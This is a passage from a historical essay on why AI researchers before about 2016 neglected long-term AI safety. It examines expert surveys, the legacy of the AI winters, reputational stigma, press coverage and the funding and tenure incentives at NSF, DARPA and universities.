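A few weeks after Etzioni's poll, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked about the danger directly in a larger survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 (21 per cent) responded in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals, so a sceptic like Dreyfus had less reason to ignore it. The respondents were somewhat newer to research, having started their doctorates 8.6 years earlier on average, compared with 11.1 years for a random sample of those who did not respond. The survey is therefore better evidence about the generation that entered the field around the time of the AAAI panel than about the people who sat on it.

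Three of the five people who ran the survey had posts at FHI, and Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute helped fund it. Apart from Etzioni's, the main surveys of this period all came from people already worried about the risk, which is a reason to look closely at their wording.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) includes the full questions. Respondents first read an argument by Russell based on instrumental convergence and the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal. He added that a system whose goal involves only some of the things people care about will often push the rest to extreme values. He compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

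Grace and colleagues then asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem. Eleven per cent of respondents said it was not a real problem, and 19 per cent said it was not an important one. Thirty-one per cent considered it moderately important, 34 per cent considered it very important, and 5 per cent placed it among the most important problems in the field.

The next question was how valuable it was to work on this problem "today", compared with other problems in AI. Here 22 per cent answered "much less valuable" and 41 per cent "less valuable". Another 28 per cent thought it about equally valuable, and only 8 per cent thought it more valuable.

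If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them had read Russell's argument and thought the problem was important, but also thought that working on it was a comparatively poor use of a researcher's time in 2016. They do not seem to have preferred other topics for being harder, since three-quarters of respondents thought this problem was at least as hard as others in the field. Grace and colleagues did not ask for reasons, but an obvious one is that the problem seemed far off. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that, within 45 years, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

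AI Impacts summarised the results as broad support among machine learning researchers "for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". The summary is fair about some of the premises but overstates support for the conclusions, because the people making those arguments wanted researchers to start work at once, and 63 per cent of respondents thought other work more valuable. Half also thought it unlikely that AI systems doing research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and only 29 per cent thought it likely. This scenario is roughly the intelligence explosion that the AAAI panel had doubted.

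The wording probably also raised agreement, because respondents read Russell's case for concern but no reply to it. In a later question, 47 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority and 11 per cent wanted a lower one. But the definition of safety research included verification and work on making machine learning easier to interpret, so a researcher who cared only about reliable medical software could have chosen a higher priority.

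When asked about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at everything, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", 10 per cent to one that was bad on balance, and 45 per cent to the two good outcomes combined. People may say 5 per cent to mean "very unlikely" without having calculated anything, a possibility AI Impacts also raised.

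### How much thought had they given it?

When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about when human-level AI would arrive, 39 per cent said a lot or a great deal, and only a third said a little or very little. But the question was only about timing, and someone can think a lot about when machines will overtake people without ever asking how to keep those machines under control.

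Their forecasts also look like opinions formed on the spot. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task better than people, and others forecast when every human occupation could be automated. Occupations are made of tasks, so every occupation must be automatable by the time machines can do every task. Yet the typical forecast was 40 years for all tasks and 90 years for all occupations. Among respondents asked for the chance within 20 years, the median was 10 per cent for all tasks and 0.01 per cent for all occupations. Researchers would probably have noticed that the two were connected if their field had debated the question.

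Respondents also didn't seem to know what their colleagues thought. Individual forecasts varied enormously, but more than half of those asked guessed that they did not disagree much with the typical AI researcher. One would expect this if researchers seldom compared their views.

Seventy-four respondents gave a specific answer when asked what people who worried about AI misunderstood. The most common answer, from 13 of them, was that worriers underestimated how far away human-level AI was at the current rate of progress. Eleven mentioned the idea that AI would control or come into conflict with people, and seven blamed the influence of fiction. These objections came from people who had met the concern mainly in newspapers and films, which is how the AAAI panel had feared the public would meet it.

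In early 2016, Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to make AI risk a major priority. Its staff asked to talk with 35 AI and machine learning researchers they did not already know well, and made a particular effort to find critics. Twenty-five agreed. About three-quarters of them were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at company laboratories, and the rest were students or junior researchers.

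The staff met only a couple of highly sceptical researchers, fewer than they had expected. Most researchers did not seem to have spent much time or energy on the risks of advanced AI. Those who had views mostly supported Open Philanthropy's goals, though not necessarily everything in its plans.

Researchers have a reason to be agreeable when a foundation with money to give asks about its plans, so their support is weaker evidence than their reported lack of prior thought about the subject. Few academics would gain anything by pretending to a funder that they had never considered a subject it cares about. The sample may also underrepresent sceptics, because a few well-known researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. If all ten missing conversations would have been with firm sceptics, adding the couple whom the staff did meet gives twelve out of 35, or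 about a third.

A third is close to the 30 per cent who told Grace and colleagues that the problem was not real or not important, and a little above the quarter of AAAI Fellows who answered "never". These groups rejected different things, and each sample is poor for different reasons. Still, none of them gives much support to the idea that most researchers had considered the concern and dismissed it. The most common position among researchers in 2016 was probably to be mildly willing to believe that there was a problem, without having studied it or intending to work on it.

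Researchers may have viewed long-term AI safety less favourably before 2016. By then they had seen two years of publicity about *Superintelligence* and Musk's $10 million gift for safety research, and many had applied for some of the money. Müller and Bostrom's survey is the only sizeable one from before the book, and it includes 29 replies from the most-cited researchers. The AAAI panel is almost the only evidence of opinion in 2009.

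### Later surveys

Researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive changed little in the next few years. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which Grace and colleagues used to check their own, reached a broader range of AI and robotics experts and found median dates of 2061 and 2065 for a 50 per cent chance. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used the same definition as the 2016 survey and found a combined forecast of 37 years, or 2059, only two years earlier than the date implied by the 2016 answers.

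The most recent survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It questioned a wider panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with good records. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert's date was 2050.

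The 29 most-cited researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom in 2013 also gave 2050 as their date, but for a machine that could match a typical person in most professions. The 2026 panel gave that date for a much more capable AI, one better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The same date for a harder target implies that experts had come to expect faster progress.

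## Why could the subject harm a researcher's reputation?

Most of the machine learning researchers who answered the 2016 survey accepted that long-term safety was a real problem. A few years earlier, someone who raised it in an AI department could expect strange looks. Stuart Russell gave some reasons in early 2014, when GiveWell asked him about the risks of AI.

GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) paraphrases Russell's account of the barriers to work on AI safety. The first was "perceived seriousness". For years, the idea that very advanced machines could harm society had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community whose members usually lacked strong technical credentials, so some researchers still thought it a less than serious area of study. The second was "defensiveness". Experts who believed deeply in the benefits of AI sometimes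 took a warning as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. The other barriers concerned researchers' time and the field's loose organisation.

AI researchers also had an older reason to be wary of big claims about AI, whoever made them. Their predecessors had made such claims and lost funding when the results did not come.

### What researchers learned from the AI winters

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and write music that critics admired. It took forty years for a computer to beat the champion. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Muehlhauser, who tracked down many of these forecasts in their original texts, placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973.

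Funders withdrew support for AI research in stages. In 1966 a US advisory committee found that no machine had translated a general scientific text and none was about to, and the government cancelled all its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and funding for neural network research nearly stopped. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a critical report on AI, which the British government used as the basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA reduced its AI funding at about the same time.

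These cuts hit some parts of the field harder than others. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept total funding up. Much of the excitement was over expert systems. By 1986, one that configured computer orders was saving its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

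Older researchers were uneasy about this. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* magazine in 1982 that when money was hard to get, people in the field had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he feared another great disappointment. In 1984 Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion among senior AI scientists by warning of an "AI Winter", the origin of the term. He thought researchers could prevent one "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

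Companies found that expert systems were expensive to keep up to date and failed on cases their rules did not cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its AI spending again soon afterwards.

Researchers were already adopting the discipline McDermott asked for. The histories Muehlhauser read agreed that most AI researchers had begun to guard against over-optimistic predictions by the mid-1970s, and during the 1980s boom some older researchers cautioned younger colleagues against overclaiming. Muehlhauser also looked at a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI or something like it. Only three date from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist and futurist Hans Moravec. The collection has only five forecasts by the field's founders from before 1971, so the drop is small, but the field was far larger by the 1980s.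 The collection also lacks several forecasts that Muehlhauser came across.

This history of hype and punishment is partly legend. People often quote Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but Muehlhauser found that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. He may therefore not have meant human-level AI. The founders' optimism was also not typical. In Michie's poll, taken the year before Lighthill's report, 42 per cent thought that machines with adult human intelligence were more than 50 years away, and only 27 per cent expected them within 20. Even so, a student who had heard only the legend would have learned not to make such forecasts.

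The ambition to build human-level AI survived the AI winters. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist sceptical of rapid progress, wrote in 2018 that the goal of human-level intelligence had probably attracted most researchers to AI in its first sixty years. If he was right, the winters changed what researchers said in public more than what they hoped to build.

### Why a warning sounded like hype

Anyone who warns that people may lose control of a machine is also claiming that somebody may build one powerful enough to get out of control. After the AI winters, that second claim was embarrassing to make.

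In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, considered what people would do if machines became smarter than they were and started to take over. He answered that, judging by the machines of the time and by how hard it was to program any general ability, this bridge was a long way in the future, "if we ever have to cross it at all". He did not argue that such machines would be harmless.

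A researcher could have warned about the danger without predicting when it would arrive, but the obvious reply was that the work could wait. Giving a date would have answered that objection, but researchers had learned from the AI winters to avoid such predictions. So a careful researcher who was privately worried had no comfortable way to say so.

Some people also feared that talk of danger could by itself bring on a new AI winter. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists this fear under "Keep it Quiet", an objection to discussing the risk on the grounds that public debate about the abilities and dangers of advanced AI might lose the field its funding or bring regulation. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has long argued that the risk is serious. He did not try to measure how many researchers shared the fear.

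AI's standing among the sciences had never been very secure. McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". AI researchers therefore probably had more reason than physicists to worry about what outsiders would think if a few of their colleagues speculated about the end of the world.

The AI winters explain the caution of older researchers better than that of people who joined the field after 2000, who could only have learned it from their supervisors. Much of the caution may also have had nothing to do with reputation. Two rounds of failed predictions were good evidence that human-level AI was hard, and a researcher who drew that conclusion would have kept quiet about the dangers even without fearing ridicule.

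### Science fiction, futurists and the Singularity Institute

When AI researchers stopped forecasting human-level AI, other people took over. Of the 65 forecasts in the collection, 18 came from what Muehlhauser called a relatively tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. Many of them used internet mailing lists to discuss the singularity and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Yudkowsky participated frequently in one of these lists before he helped found the Singularity Institute.

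The group that worried about AI remained tiny and mostly outside universities. Katja Grace, who later led the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, stayed with some of its members in California in 2009. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, she recalled about twenty of them in the southern San Francisco Bay Area, with many more commenting on blogs. Yudkowsky was self-taught and had no degree. A computer scientist who looked up the institute in those years would have found blog posts, a conference about the singularity and few papers of the kind academics respect.

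Critics used these associations to dismiss the subject. According to LessWrong's *AGI skepticism*, some argued that predictions of human-level AI in the near future were religion rather than science or engineering. The same page quotes Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had written about AI for decades. His objection was about the difficulty of the problem, but he still referred to his opponents by the name of their movement. He thought life and intelligence were far more complex than "the current singularitarians seem to believe", and doubted that machines would reach that level in the next couple of centuries.

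The best evidence that mainstream researchers associated concerns about long-term AI safety with futurists and science fiction is a statement by the AAAI panel of 2008–2009. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, the panel wrote that it was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". Turing, Wiener and Good, who all had strong credentials, had raised the same concerns earlier. But by 2009, a researcher who publicly agreed with them risked being grouped with futurists and novelists, since those were the people the panel had chosen to answer.

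The subject's association with futurism was partly fair. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, told TIME in 2023 that he had forecast a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028 after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. That was more than twenty years earlier, when he was a software engineer. Legg then went back to university to study AI and wrote a doctoral thesis in Switzerland called *Machine Super Intelligence*. So at least one research group was willing to supervise the topic, even though Legg had come to it through a popular book.

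Researchers also objected that many people working on AI safety did not write code. Yampolskiy replied that a person need not work in a laboratory to understand the danger of pandemics from biological weapons. His reply defends the general worry, because the arguments about badly chosen goals do not depend on programming skill. It is a weaker defence of claims about how soon a dangerous system might appear or how its designers would build it, which depend heavily on experience with real systems.

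Scientists do not have time to examine every alarming claim, so they can reasonably start with those from people who have been right about technical matters before. But this also leads them to overlook a good argument if the first people to make it lack such a record.

### Warnings heard as attacks on the field

Most AI researchers thought their work would do a lot of good. Russell also considered the likely effects of AI large and, on balance, positive, but he told GiveWell that his colleagues were mistaken about the trade-off. He argued that people would get none of the benefits of advanced AI if they deployed it recklessly, and that society would tolerate the technology only if it seemed safe, as with nuclear power. On this view, raising safety concerns protects the field. Researchers who heard only technophobia in such concerns had little wish to spend time on them.

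Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, began research in 1986 but became seriously alarmed about AI only in 2023. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and that it is painful to think the work could contribute to something destructive. He thought it was human nature to brush such ideas aside or look for reassuring arguments. He had read Russell's 2019 book before publication and understood its argument, but went on feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way".

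Bengio also gave a much simpler reason in the same essay. Human-level AI had seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He also assumed that human-level AI would probably look quite different from existing methods, which made safety measures hard to design in advance. A researcher with no emotional stake could have believed all of this. Bengio's essay therefore supports Russell's point about defensiveness, but it doesn't show that defensiveness mattered more than how far away the danger seemed.

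Deep learning researchers may have been especially sensitive about their reputations, because other scientists had only just stopped dismissing them. David Krueger, who later studied under Bengio, first heard about deep learning in 2009, from a professor at an American medical school who introduced it in five minutes and then repeated the conventional wisdom that neural networks "don't work". By 2012, neural networks were winning competitions. After waiting so long for their methods to succeed, researchers may understandably not have wanted to hear that success was dangerous.

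Researchers occasionally acted on this defensiveness. Yampolskiy reported that after a paper described how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it. They were concerned about how such a publication could affect the development and funding of AI research. He did not name them, so nobody can check how many there were or how strongly they expressed their concern.

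Defensiveness cannot fully explain the neglect, because researchers were already ignoring long-term safety when hardly anyone was accusing them. Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away with the impression that most people in the field were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances in AI. Other workshops on human-level AI had concentrated on whether it was feasible. Researchers seem to have found other questions more interesting.

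### Press coverage and film robots

AI researchers had long distrusted journalists. In 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person, and that within months it would reach genius level and then have "incalculable" powers. Minsky denied having said it. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said Darrach wrote as if he had seen things he never saw. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could travel about the moon for months, although according to one history Muehlhauser consulted, it could barely get down a straight corridor.

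Writers kept citing the article for decades as proof of the field's early hype. AI researchers had to answer for a forecast of machines beyond human control that a journalist had probably made up. A researcher who remembered this had a practical reason not to discuss AI forecasts or loss of control with reporters.

Press coverage increased sharply in 2014, after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and celebrities such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk issued their own warnings. Newspapers often illustrated these stories with the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films. This misrepresented Bostrom's argument, which did not depend on machines that set out to destroy humanity. Researchers who knew the argument only from newspapers could reject it by pointing out, correctly, that nobody was building robots that hate people.

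Yampolskiy suggested that sensational coverage had given many AI researchers a "Terminator-aversion", so that any mention of risk reminded them of Hollywood. He offered no data for this guess, but it fits some of what researchers said, including the comments of the seven respondents in the 2016 survey who blamed fiction for other people's fears.

Krueger remembered the same reaction in Montreal. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of his arguments with other AI researchers, he wrote that the media discussed simplified versions of Bostrom's ideas and that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. Bengio told people he thought the concerns arose because "people read too much science fiction", and he went on Canadian radio to play them down.

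The coverage also helped the subject. Krueger thought his colleagues would happily have kept ignoring it, and engaged with it only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. He thought this benefit easily outweighed some distortion. Sceptical journalists also simplified things. Early in 2015 Bengio sent his research group an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's first open letter on AI. Krueger pointed out to the group that the journalist who wrote it had since admitted to underplaying the institute's interest in immediate action on superintelligence.

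### What people who raised the subject remembered

Krueger gives the most detailed account from inside an AI department. He began a master's degree at Montreal in 2013, largely because he worried about human extinction, and as far as he knows he was the second person to enter the field for that reason. One evening a labmate asked the others at the table what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would probably "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He wrote that in the arguments that followed over the next few years, virtually everyone he talked to mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

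Krueger was recalling a conversation from more than ten years earlier, and he admitted that he did not remember it very well. His answer was also a startling one to give over drinks, and a milder one might have got a milder response. More importantly, before he arrived, he thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might be looking forward to AI replacing people, or might not really have thought about the danger. He found that they mostly had not thought about it, rather than having considered and rejected it. His labmates seemed surprised that he had a view at all, which is not how people usually respond to an opinion their profession has already condemned.

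Krueger also reproduced an email from the time, which is better evidence than his memory. He sent it to the whole research group in reply to Bengio's message about the open letter. He sided mostly with "the alarmists" and wrote that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He was trying to persuade his colleagues, so he had a reason to exaggerate how respectable the field was. Still, the email started a discussion of 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger may have been losing the argument, but Bengio, his supervisor, was at least taking part in it. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio said that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, which also suggests he was less dismissive than his remark about science fiction implies.

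Legg met similar reactions at DeepMind. He told TIME that he used to bring up human-level AI and its risks with job applicants to see how they would react, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He also said that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto group, had both thought he was "pretty crazy". But they were reacting to his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028, which they could have rejected on the evidence available, whatever they thought about the danger.

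Yampolskiy listed many insults that sceptics had used, among them "pseudoscientific", "luddite" and "Terminator-like fantasies". He took them from public debate in general, and some of the most colourful, such as "AI weenies", came from a web developer. He was hardly neutral, since he called some of his opponents "deniers" and compared them to people who deny climate change. The list shows that ridicule was easy to find, but it is poor evidence of what happened in AI departments before 2016.

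Grace mentions no ridicule in her memoir. She spent those years studying philosophy and visiting people who shared the concern, so she had fewer chances to be ridiculed.

All of these people were worried about AI when they told their stories, including Bengio, who had changed his mind. Early believers have an obvious temptation to remember their critics as harsher and more foolish than they were, and people who met only polite indifference have less to write about. Hindsight is less of a problem with Russell's interview, because he gave it in February 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out. He knew the field as well as anyone, though he was already worried too and advised a Cambridge centre on existential risk. The AAAI panel's own words support what he said about science fiction and futurists. The independent evidence of open mockery is much weaker. Open Philanthropy met a couple of highly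 sceptical researchers in 2016, but that does not suggest the profession was hostile.

These witnesses described embarrassment, which can be enough to keep a junior researcher quiet, but none described losing a job, a grant or a publication because of the subject. Researchers who did stay quiet probably never wrote about the experience, so the surviving accounts may leave out the people most affected.

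## What did academic careers and research funding reward?

An academic career in AI depended on publications, grants and students, and before 2015 work on long-term safety offered little prospect of any of them. Because hardly any university posts or public grants were meant for such work, few researchers can have based a job or grant application on it.

### The missing framework

Russell thought the main obstacle was technical. He told GiveWell in February 2014 that research on the risks of AI lacked a framework. In an established area of AI, such as speech recognition, researchers agreed on the problem, could state it mathematically, and could measure whether a new program did better than the last. Nobody could do this for the problem of controlling a machine far more capable than any that existed. Until somebody could, Russell considered money from DARPA or the National Science Foundation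 (NSF) "conceivable but unlikely".

Researchers had no framework for studying long-term AI safety, so they could not write proposals that a public agency was likely to fund. Without funding, universities had little reason to create posts in the subject, and professors could not pay students to work on it. As a result, so few people worked on it that nobody produced a framework.

Russell described only the link between the framework and funding. American universities used grants to support students in computing research, so a professor whose topic could not win grants had fewer students to work on it. NSF's computing directorate had a budget of more than $850 million in fiscal year 2013. It estimated that its grants would support nearly 8,000 senior researchers and over 7,000 students, according to the Computing Research Association's article *CISE Looks Ahead to 2014* (2013).

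Russell's suggested solution was for about a dozen researchers to spend a week or two on a retreat, then take a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results. After that, DARPA or NSF might pay for a full research programme. The retreat would have cost little money, but it needed the time of people who were busy with near-term problems. Russell listed this demand on their time as a separate barrier. He also described the AI community as large but fragmented, with no international body to issue guidelines on ethics and good practice. This helps explain why the field had no common position on safety, but not why individual researchers chose other topics.

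MIRI was trying to build its own framework, but even sympathetic outsiders doubted that it was the right one. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed their plans with Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher (transcript in Open Philanthropy, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). Yudkowsky did not believe that statistical testing could give even 90 per cent confidence in a superintelligence, because the system would eventually face conditions unlike those of the tests. Steinhardt objected to relying entirely on formal proof. Amodei doubted that an AI system would be dangerous just because it contained a vision program that nobody fully understood.

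These four people all took the problem seriously but could not agree on what would count as evidence that a system was safe. Reviewers who had never thought about the problem would have found it even harder to judge a proposal. MIRI also had little experience applying for grants. Muehlhauser mentioned grant writing as one of several things MIRI was trying out.

### How NSF chose projects

The National Science Foundation (NSF) mostly waited for researchers to propose projects. Its staff assigned each proposal to an existing programme, where a programme officer handled it, according to a report on its review process (NSF, 2005). The officer normally consulted outside experts before recommending whether to fund it. A proposal on long-term safety would probably have gone to Robust Intelligence, NSF's main AI programme, and the reviewers would have been people who worked on narrow AI.

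Competition for NSF grants was severe. In the 2013 fiscal year, the computing directorate received nearly 7,500 proposals and planned to fund just over 1,500, or about one in five. *NSF Merit Review Process* (2014), a news item from the American Institute of Physics, reports that the success rate across NSF fell from 31 per cent in 2001 to 22 per cent in 2013. When so few proposals are funded, one unenthusiastic reviewer can be enough to get a proposal rejected.

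Dietterich told GiveWell that research grants would probably make academics more interested in safety, but that the proposals might be hard to evaluate. He hoped that NSF would fund the subject in the long run, ideally with its computing and social science directorates working together, though the agency sorted proposals by existing programme.

NSF also had to defend individual grants to politicians. In May 2013 it refused a request from Lamar Smith, chairman of the House science committee, to see reviewers' comments on specific awards (Drobnis 2013, *National Science Foundation says No*). The dispute did not involve AI, but it may have made officials more careful about projects that would sound strange when read out in Congress.

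### How DARPA chose projects

DARPA worked differently, and on paper it suited long-term safety much better. Allan Steinhardt, its former chief scientist, described its methods in GiveWell's *A conversation with Allan Steinhardt on June 13, 2013* (2013). The agency had roughly 100 employees and did not use peer review. Programme managers, all experts in their fields, pitched ideas to the director, the office directors and a handful of scientists. If a pitch succeeded, the manager received a budget and decided how to spend it. DARPA looked for work nobody else was doing and accepted that projects might fail.

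Steinhardt thought peer review harmed innovation, partly because an applicant's competitors judged the application. He was not a neutral judge, since he was comparing DARPA, his old agency, with its rivals. But if he was right about how DARPA worked, persuading one programme manager might have been enough to start a programme on long-term safety. DARPA had also paid for short-term think tanks of experts, which sound much like Russell's retreat.

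Other features of DARPA made this unlikely. Its managers found projects by asking military branches and research organisations what problems they had, and controlling a superintelligence was not yet a problem for any of them. Managers also stayed for only a few years and DARPA expected results in that time, so they had little reason to choose a problem that might not arise for decades.

DARPA's CALO project, which Dietterich worked on in the 2000s, is a good example of what the agency did fund. CALO was an office assistant meant to learn from experience, but it could run for only about a week before its memory filled the disks. Several of its researchers went on to develop Siri, Apple's voice assistant. By a funding agency's standards, the project was a success, because the money produced new abilities and, eventually, a product that millions of people used.

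Dietterich said that funding agencies tended to be less interested in safety than in improving the basic capabilities of AI systems. He had first-hand experience of DARPA funding, though the notes of his interview contain no figures on this. He also said that AI researchers regarded safety as a legitimate subject, and cited work by Oren Etzioni and Dan Weld on why Asimov's laws of robotics would be hard to implement. For instance, a program would have to decide whether an action contributed indirectly to injuring somebody. On his account, funding was a bigger problem for safety research than respectability, at least when the research concerned familiar kinds of robots and programs.

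The armed forces did pay for some safety-related work when it also made their machines more useful. Each drone then needed several pilots and support staff, and the military wanted one pilot to control several drones, so it funded research on systems that act alone but consult a person about difficult decisions. The hard part is getting the machine to recognise which decisions are difficult, an ability that would also help control a much more capable system. The US Air Force also had a programme on testing and verifying autonomous systems, although Russell expected it to concentrate on the next generation of military craft and weapons.

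### An assistant professor in 2013

A hypothetical assistant professor of computer science starts at an American research university in autumn 2013 and wants to work on long-term safety. She has about six years before the university decides whether to give her tenure, a permanent post. Departments differ, but hers will probably look at her papers at leading conferences, grants, doctoral students, and letters from senior researchers elsewhere who know her specialty.

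Before 2016, a researcher working on long-term AI safety could send her papers to NIPS, ICML or the AAAI conference. Reviewers there usually expected a theorem or an experiment that compared a new method with older ones. If she wrote about how to stop a future machine from resisting shutdown, she had no such machine to experiment on and no older method to beat. She might prove a theorem, but she would first have to persuade the reviewers that her definitions described a real problem. Philosophy journals and conferences on artificial general intelligence would be more likely to accept her work, but publications there would probably count for less in her department.

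If each NSF proposal has a one in five chance of being funded and the decisions are independent, a researcher who submits three has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one grant. If doubts about long-term AI safety as a topic halve the chance for each proposal, the figure falls to 27 per cent. The halving is a guess, and the true effect could easily be larger for a topic without a framework.

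The tenure schedule is a worse problem. Suppose she organises Russell's retreat in the summer of 2014 and the framework takes three years. She can then send NSF a convincing proposal in late 2017 and, if it succeeds at the first attempt, start spending the money in 2018. Her department will begin to consider her tenure case a year later, when any doctoral student paid from the grant is still years from finishing. She also needs letters from experts in her specialty, but only about ten people in the world work on it full-time, and few of them are professors.

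A sensible adviser would tell a student interested in long-term AI safety to choose a neighbouring topic, such as how robots can learn what people want by watching them. She could test her methods on existing robots, publish in the usual places and describe the work as a way to make household machines more reliable. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggested that this was common because most work potentially relevant to human survival also helps with smaller problems, and researchers are more likely to explain it by those concrete uses. Her work would be useful, but other students who read her papers might never learn that it had anything to do with long-term safety.

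A researcher without tenure could also wait until she had it before working on long-term AI safety. But many AI professors already had tenure and could have taken up the subject without risking their jobs. Very few did, so the tenure system cannot be the whole explanation. Senior professors still needed grants to pay their students, who would later need jobs. Many had also spent decades becoming expert in something else, so Russell's argument about what researchers give up by spending time on safety applies most to them.

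### Writing about benefits and leaving out harms

Conferences and funding agencies usually didn't expect computer scientists to discuss the harm their work might do. In the essay *It's Time to Do Something* (2021, first published as a blog post in 2018), Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues complained that researchers routinely described the expected benefits of their work to society and "almost never" considered its negative effects. They compared this to doctors writing about what a treatment cures but not its side effects.

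NSF already required every proposal to include a section on "broader impacts". Applicants normally used it to list benefits, and Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to insist on harms as well. They also wanted universities to consider a researcher's choice of projects when deciding on hiring, tenure and promotion, as universities already did with plagiarism. Their proposal implies that departments were not yet considering project choice in these decisions.

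The essay records the impressions of twelve researchers who knew the field, not a count of papers or proposals. It covers near-term issues, such as privacy, jobs and fake videos, and does not mention loss of control. But if researchers rarely discussed harms already in the news, they had even less reason to discuss harms from machines that did not exist.

Requiring researchers to discuss harms might not have helped long-term safety much before 2014. Hecht and colleagues suggested that reviewers could begin by asking only about harms that had received significant media coverage. Under that rule, hardly anyone would have had to mention loss of control in 2013, though many would have after the publicity for *Superintelligence* in 2014.

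Critch and Krueger attributed the shortage of technical writing on existential risk from AI partly to computer science's lack of a culture of assessing harms. They also thought the safety of humanity was a difficult goal for any single researcher to pursue because it involves so many people, present and future. As late as 2020, they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length.

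### The pull of companies

Companies also rewarded researchers for making AI more capable. Russell told GiveWell that a company or an individual researcher could gain billions of dollars from a marginal improvement in an AI algorithm. For example, a small improvement to a program that chooses advertisements can be worth a great deal when the program runs billions of times a day. Google's purchase of the Toronto group's start-up in 2013 showed graduate students in machine learning that companies would pay for expertise in neural networks.

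So few people were working on long-term safety that it is hard to show company salaries drew anyone away from it. The salaries probably mattered more because they increased the pay that machine learning researchers gave up by doing any other work. A student who chose safety in 2013 gave up the prospect of a well-paid job as well as an easier academic career.

Most of this money went to narrow AI. Dietterich thought there was much less economic reason to automate tasks people already did well than tasks machines could do better, and that there might be no strong incentive to build human-level AI at all. If he was right, companies also had little commercial reason to study how to control it. DeepMind was an exception, since its founders did want to build human-level AI.

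### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Philanthropists could have funded AI safety research before it had a framework, and they did not have to satisfy Congress. Holden Karnofsky seemed a likely funder. He co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and that year met people who told him about Yudkowsky's work. He found the subject fascinating and thought it deserved more serious attention than it was getting. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, he called it a shame that many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

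GiveWell at first looked for charities with proven, cost-effective programmes that could grow, so it had no way to recommend research on machines that did not exist. In 2011 it set up GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of giving and later became Open Philanthropy. In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He thought withholding money from the institute would probably help its mission more than further donations would.

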